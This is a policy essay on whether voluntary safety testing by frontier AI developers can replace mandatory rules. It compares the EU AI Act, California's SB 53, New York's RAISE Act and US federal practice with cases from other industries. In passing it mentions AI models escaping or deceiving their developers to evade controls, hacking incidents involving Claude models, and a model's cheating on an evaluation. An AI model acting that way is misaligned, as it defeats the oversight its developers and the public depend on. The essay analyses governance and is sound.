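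The most demanding proposals came in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the wait as a speed limit meant to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

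In February 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested an international body that would monitor dangerous AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Such a body would cover rivals that American law cannot reach. But governments would have to agree to create it, and until they do, supporting the idea commits a company to very little.

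A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose giving a government the power to stop its training runs. But the companies made most of these proposals after states had begun to pass their own laws and after several dangerous incidents. Once some regulation looks likely, a company may prefer one national law that it helped to write over several state laws written without its help.

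### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been privately offering lawmakers a draft of such a law. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the framework Anthropic had published in June, but the draft was weaker than the framework in several respects.

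| | Public framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must be qualified; governments and industry should set standards for them | Register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves; the department can never set standards for them |
| Risk that justifies blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
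| Power to block | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, after the department makes a detailed case |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Overrides SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois |

Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators without common standards would compete to offer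 the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic's draft went further than the FRONTIER Act in preempting, or overriding, state laws. Both would replace state laws on frontier AI and leave matters such as child safety to the states, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is now. The Commerce Department could not raise the standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

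Forestalling regulation is different from preempting state law, but the draft could have done both. A weak federal law would have given Congress a reason to consider the problem solved, while removing the states' power to do more. The draft did not meet the condition that Anthropic's framework sets for overriding state law, because it fell short of the framework on both evaluators and blocking.

Some parts of the draft were stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises its security requirements and its provisions on automated AI research and on models that escape their controls. Evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The narrow power to block also has an innocent explanation. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, and a company in that position might reasonably want a court to check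 the government. But the word "imminent" echoes the amendments Anthropic sought to SB 1047 in 2024, before any such dispute.

After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the preemption language "not precise enough". In December, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Amodei's explanation that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, the team had gone further than intended, and he had not read the result.

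That account may well be true, and it makes a deliberate plan by Amodei less likely. It is less reassuring about Anthropic, whose staff gave lawmakers a text that would have protected developers from government action more than the public framework did. Lawmakers would have voted on that text whatever Amodei intended, and the company's spokesperson defended it as the same policy as the framework.

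### Escaping rules and burdening rivals

Critics call much of this regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company may want rules so weak that they barely affect it or, nearly the opposite, rules strict enough to hurt its competitors.

Suppose a compulsory audit costs every developer $20 million a year. That would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, based on its $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could gain from such a rule even if the audits found nothing, because the rule would weaken smaller rivals far more.

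David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of the second strategy. In October 2025 he said the company was using fear to capture regulation and was damaging startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that it had supported exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from SB 53. That is a good answer for startups, but it does not cover companies just above the threshold, for which the audit in the example would be most expensive. In December 2026 Axios reported that Sacks had also called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture".

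A slowdown might also protect the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the slowdown. This objection holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine. But the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would first affect the company with the strongest new model. A rival a few weeks behind could use the time to catch up, so the rule might hurt the leader most.

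The leaked draft fits the first strategy better than it fits Sacks's accusation, as Hashim's criticism implies. Self-certified evaluators competing on price would not burden rivals much, and every frontier developer would benefit if models were hard to block. Stricter standards for evaluators would address Hashim's criticism but make Sacks's accusation somewhat stronger.

Companies can also shape regulation by choosing which dangers people discuss. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. The Associated Press report also cites experts who think the companies are trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and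 OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

Amodei gave a longer reply to Calvin, who had listed nine actions by Anthropic that seemed to contradict its commitment to safety. One was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed hacking incidents involving its Claude models to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted part of the letter. A company that explains an incident to lawmakers in this way can make a new law look less urgent without mentioning any bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted that Anthropic should have handled the letter and the draft bill better.

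Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly actions for safety outweighed such mistakes, citing its strong safeguards against biological misuse, the delayed release of Mythos, and its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular. Amodei said that Anthropic had wanted a stronger bill. Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Even so, a company interested only in avoiding rules would have had little reason to help pass SB 53, since SB 1047 had already failed and no federal regulation was expected soon.

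### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donations are another way to influence regulation, and they can change how much it costs the public to campaign for a law. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reported in October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates in the 2026 election cycle. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million.

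On the other side, executives and investors set up Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It still had more than $31 million at the end of June 2026, and had supported more than 25 Republicans and more than 15 Democrats. These sums do not show which side spent more, because the safety figure is money spent, while the $100 million was promised and the $31 million was still unspent. Curi reports that groups favouring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected.

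People in the AI industry fund both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Greg Brockman of OpenAI withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Some of the safety donors were researchers at AI companies. A company's leaders, lobbyists and researchers may therefore want different laws.

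The spending may still have had an effect before anyone voted. Jacob Eliosoff, an investment manager who donated to candidates on the safety side, feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich group was ready to attack them. Donors who protect such candidates pay part of the cost of campaigning for regulation, and the model predicts that this will push companies to do more voluntary testing.

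Anthropic's safety compute probably cost at least $200 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, about four times what the safety side spent on the elections. If Anthropic's only aim were to avoid regulation, political donations would look like a cheaper way to do it. Politics is therefore unlikely to explain most of its safety budget, although it could still explain which results the company publicises.

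### Telling intent from effect

If companies test voluntarily mainly to keep regulation away, they should test less when regulation becomes less likely. OpenAI's record fits this. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Trump revoked Biden's order the following January, and by April 2025 OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of months to evaluate models. When lawmakers became interested again in 2026, OpenAI tested more and cancelled a launch. But competition had also intensified by 2025, and the incidents of 2026 gave the company good reasons of its own to be careful.

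A better test would compare companies under the same commercial pressure but different political pressure. If developers tested less for releases in countries with no prospect of regulation, or stopped a type of test soon after a bill requiring it failed, competition would be a less convincing explanation. This would show that political pressure affected testing, but developers could still have had other motives.

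Requests to lawmakers are more direct evidence of intent. OpenAI's 2025 letter shows that it wanted a voluntary agreement to count in place of state requirements, but not that it made such agreements for that purpose. The similarity between SB 53 and the companies' existing frameworks is evidence only of a possible effect, since lawmakers may copy existing practice because it is familiar and companies know how to follow it.

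Internal documents would be the strongest evidence of developers' intent. In 1954, American tobacco companies announced a committee to fund research into smoking and health. Documents that emerged in lawsuits decades later showed that public relations had been one of its main purposes from the start. A comparable document from a frontier AI developer might be a budget request that justified safety evaluations on the grounds that they would help defeat a bill. No such document appears to have become public.

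## Whether voluntary testing can replace mandatory rules

Voluntary testing can replace a law only if it achieves what the law would have achieved, including at companies that would rather not test. A developer's motives do not settle whether it does, and neither does the share of its budget that it spends. To protect the public as well as a good law would, an arrangement has to pass five tests:

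- It covers every company whose models could do serious harm.
- It sets a minimum standard, so that a company cannot get by with a few easy tests.
- Someone who does not depend on the developer checks the results.
- A company that skips its tests or hides the results pays a real price.
- Someone can stop a release if the results are bad enough.

Laws can be ineffective too. A statute with wide exemptions and a trivial fine may achieve less than a good voluntary programme, so voluntary testing has to be compared with the laws that actually exist.

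### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing by companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These companies must evaluate each model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", red-team it and document the results. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Recital 114, an explanatory passage published with the Act, says the evaluations are needed particularly before a model's first release. It leaves companies some choice between internal and independent outside testing.

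The Act does not specify how many hacking exercises to run or how many tokens to allow for each. A code of practice supplies some of the detail. One measure, which METR quotes, requires companies that sign the code to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a further level to test for. The code also requires them to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

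Developers must test their models whether or not they sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal standard, while one that has not signed must show the Commission other adequate means of complying. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and still has to meet the testing requirement.

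Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those rules concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The delay did not affect the new powers over general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sole responsibility for supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose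 model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office can therefore examine a chatbot together with the model behind it.

The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can ask for access to the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access or ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million.

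That penalty is serious, though not overwhelming. In the hypothetical race between two developers described earlier, one company gained $1 billion by cutting tests, so even a guaranteed fine of $900 million would not quite have deterred it. Losing the European market would cost a company far more than the fine.

The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, which its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls the "first tool of choice". It keeps its stronger powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. Developers also do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Commission has to notice a danger in time to act on it.

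The Act is also weak on unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The duty to assess risks does cover those from a model's development, so a developer could not ignore that period entirely. But the Act's main duties depend on a model being placed on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release.

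### California and New York's duty to follow a published policy

American states instead require developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but let them choose the tests.

Suppose one developer's framework promises forty hacking exercises, each run eight times with a budget of 50 million tokens. Another's promises ten exercises, each run once with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. If both developers keep their promises, both comply with a rule requiring them to publish and follow a framework. Under a rule requiring state-of-the-art testing, the second developer would have to explain why its tests were good enough.

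California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside assessors, and manage risks from using models internally. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved.

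A company would almost certainly have to assess its models to comply, but it decides how demanding the assessment is. It can also lower its own standard, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer that had promised to pause dangerous work could therefore legally withdraw the promise, much as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026.

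SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from misrepresenting how well they follow their safety frameworks. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and California's law is clearer on this point than Europe's.

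The penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). At the earlier estimate of $11.5 million a week, delaying a launch could cost that much in about fifteen hours. The fine alone would not persuade a developer in a close race to spend another week on tests it had promised, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

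The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but all but one of the categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on how lawyers read that last category.

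A July 2025 version of California's bill would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law dropped this requirement. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law also lacks the "kill switch" of earlier proposals.

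New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law into line with California's.

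Some differences remain in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by large developers, will enforce the filing rules and can require further reporting. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but contains no test results, so the office cannot use it to keep out a dangerous model.

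Neither the European law nor the two state laws require a developer to publish what it spends on testing. A company could comply with all three whether it spent 0.5 or 5 per cent of its R&D budget on testing.

### The mixed federal position

No general US federal law requires frontier developers to test their models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, and a company that declined to take part would apparently break no rule.

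That same month the government showed that it could compel a company anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

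Officials can therefore stop a release, but developers do not know which test results would make them do so. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Without a published standard, a careful company cannot be sure that officials will allow a release if its test results are good, and a careless company may hope to avoid a block through good political relations. The power may still have prevented harm in June, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did.

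### How each arrangement does on the five tests

The entries for laws describe what the texts allow, not how firmly officials will use their powers. That is especially hard to predict in Europe, where enforcement began only four months ago.

| Test | Voluntary practice | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every relevant company | No. Companies can decline, and most leading Chinese developers have not signed the Seoul commitments | Mostly. It covers all powerful models on the EU market, but fewer duties apply before release | Partly. The main duties apply only above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Partly. It uses the same thresholds | No. The framework is voluntary, and known interventions concerned individual companies |
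| Sets a minimum standard | No. Each company writes its own framework | Partly. Tests must reflect the state of the art, but the details come from a code | No. The company chooses its tests and thresholds | No. The company chooses here too | No. The government has published no standard |
| Independent check | Partly. Outsiders test some models, on terms the developer sets | Yes. The AI Office can test a model or appoint experts | No. A company need only describe how it uses outsiders | No. It has no compulsory audit | Partly. Officials can test models that companies submit |
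| Consequences for failure | Weak. The company risks bad publicity and lost customers | Yes. Fines can reach 3% of turnover | Weak. Fines stop at $1 million per violation | Weak. Fines stop at $3 million per violation | Unclear. Declining access has no stated penalty, but export controls can be costly |
| Can stop a release | Only if the developer chooses to | Yes. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, though it need not approve one first | No. The state has no such power | No. A missing filing is a violation, but a dangerous result does not block a release | Yes, through export controls, but without published criteria |

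Voluntary practice cannot replace the European law if the Commission enforces it. SB 53 adds less to voluntary practice, because the leading companies had already published frameworks, as California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings. Its main gains are that large developers cannot opt out and can be punished for lying about their tests.

A careful company's own testing may well exceed what any of these laws requires. OpenAI applied a standard that no American statute imposed when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but such a decision protects the public only from that company's model.

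### What happened when chemical companies regulated themselves

Other industries have tried voluntary rules long enough for researchers to measure the results. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the early years, the association did not require outside checks and had no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

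King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. They found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members.

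A company that joins a respected programme shares its reputation, whether or not it does what the programme requires. This attracts companies with something to hide and gives them little reason to change. But members and non-members differed in other ways, so slower progress among members does not prove that the programme made them worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this problem more carefully in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent.

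Neither study found any improvement, which matters more than the precise figure. The researchers in both studies could tell that Responsible Care was not working only because a 1986 federal law required members and non-members to report their emissions. Nothing comparable exists for AI testing, so if a voluntary programme for frontier developers were failing in the same way, outsiders might not find out.

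Laws that leave the details to companies have a better record. In the 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to study their own use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, without prescribing the reductions. Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws, and found that plants required to plan reduced their toxic releases more. This is encouraging for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which work similarly. One difference is that factories often save money by looking for waste, whereas looking for dangers often gives a developer a reason to delay a product.

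### What changes when someone is watching

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when companies keep promises to police themselves. They followed American industrial plants from 1993 to 2003, all subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of the plants had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to look for, report and correct their own violations in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants then complied better with the law.

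Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of companies' willingness to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

The finding about poor compliers is the biggest problem for supporters of voluntary AI testing, because the companies whose promises the public most needs are the least likely to keep them. Given the finding about threats, a company that makes commitments only because an official has threatened it may do the minimum, so regulators would probably do better to inspect every developer routinely than to put pressure on one at a time.

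Monitors also have to be independent, and being paid by the companies they check can compromise that. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution.

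The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Its results are still relevant to the federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which would have let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. They suggest that forbidding payment that depends on the findings would not have been enough to keep those evaluators honest.

### Boeing and the limits of mandatory testing

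Aircraft makers must prove to a regulator that a new design is safe, yet two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. There were about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office with just over 40 staff. In its final report, published in September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described how this system failed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds if the software activated wrongly, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Several of the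 employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

Boeing employees had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it.

A voluntary system would not have prevented the failure at Boeing. The tests were compulsory, and the crucial one correctly identified the danger. The failure came afterwards, when people who depended on Boeing decided what to tell the regulator. The same could happen at a frontier AI developer whose staff find an alarming result just before a launch, or whose outside testers need its approval to publish.

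The case also does not prove that delegation is always a mistake. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer, and it could not have hired enough engineers to check everything itself. It also had the power to ground the aircraft, and American states have no equivalent power over AI models. The FAA used that power after the second crash, although later than many other countries, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

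### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandatory testing argue that any test written into law will soon be out of date. Suppose a law had required a set of hacking exercises in early 2025, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI found that recent models can do much more with larger budgets, so a developer could now pass the test honestly with a model far more capable than the result implied.

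A law can avoid this by stating the aim and leaving the details to a document that experts revise, as the EU did with Article 55 and its code. But the details may not be ready in time. Standards for high-risk systems were late, and the EU cited the delay as one reason for postponing the rules themselves. The phrase "state of the art" is also vague enough for a company's lawyers to argue about. The flexible approach is still better than a fixed list of tests, because some duty remains in place when an update is late, whereas an obsolete test gives false reassurance.

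A second difficulty is that the people best able to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them, and earn far more there than a government would pay. A regulator without the expertise to interpret a test may approve an unsafe model or block a safe one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

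Governments can acquire the skill, however. AISI tests models from the leading developers and has published some of the best evidence on how token budgets change the results. The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). New York will charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. A regulator also needs only enough expertise to reproduce a few chosen results and ask why something is missing, because it does not have to repeat every test. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that even this takes many staff.

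The cost to small firms is easier to deal with. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million spares start-ups an expensive audit, but it also exempts any small company that trains a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which finds that such companies may need regulating in future. Thresholds based on training compute can also fail as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is far below the American thresholds and only just above the European one, though the model would be no less dangerous.

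California's Department of Technology has to review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, which should help if the legislature acts on them. Regulators could also use a cheap test to decide which developers must run expensive ones. For example, every developer above a low compute threshold might run basic biological and hacking tests, and only those whose models scored highly would have to pay for uplift trials and outside evaluators.

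Perhaps the best objection to mandatory rules is that compliance can replace judgement. When a company has to pass a list of tests, its managers may ask whether the model passed instead of whether it is safe. Staff who would have spent a week investigating an odd result spend it on paperwork. A single number can also depend on a lot of judgement that isn't visible in it. If a law had limited a model's time horizon to 100 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol was legal would have depended on how METR counted the model's cheating.

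Lawmakers can reduce this danger by requiring a safety argument as well as a test score. The developer would explain why it considers the model safe, list the results that suggest otherwise, and answer questions from an evaluator who is free to run other tests. This allows for judgement but makes the outcome less predictable, which companies reasonably dislike. It also gives officials more discretion, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows why developers might worry about how officials would use it. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would address much of that concern.

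None of these objections favours leaving testing entirely to the companies, because voluntary tests also go out of date, outsiders are even less able to question them, and companies can treat their own frameworks as checklists. The objections are stronger against detailed rules on how to test than against a requirement that companies test, report the results honestly and let outsiders check them.

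### How the two can work together

Ayres and Braithwaite gave the standard account of a system that combines voluntary cooperation with enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts by trusting and persuading companies, then moves to warnings, fines and finally closure if they do not cooperate. Companies cooperate at the early stage because they know that the later ones exist. The Commission's plan to hold technical discussions first and keep fines and recalls in reserve follows the same logic.

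Voluntary testing is still useful in such a system because companies see new dangers first. A developer can invent a test for a problem that no lawmaker has heard of, and rivals can copy it within months. The OECD report *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed voluntary submissions from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It found that many were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, and that larger technology firms tended to be more advanced. Lawmakers can require all other companies to adopt a test that has proved useful at the leading ones. Similarly, Anthropic suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and tighten it as models become more capable and outside evaluation matures.

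If every voluntary test soon becomes compulsory, the developers that test most may hesitate to invent new ones, particularly if they expect to do badly. Regulators could protect these developers by not punishing them for alarming results they report promptly, and by reserving the heaviest penalties for concealment. The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar bargain with the plants that Short and Toffel studied.

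Nuclear power is one of the best examples of self-regulation backed by the state. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every operator joined because they knew that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Expert teams inspected and rated each plant, and the institute's president told the operators' chief executives which of them were doing badly. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes how this peer pressure contributed to large improvements in safety.

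The institute's criticism was not always enough by itself. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The institute then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The institute's inspectors had understood the problem before the government acted, but the owner took them seriously only after the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.
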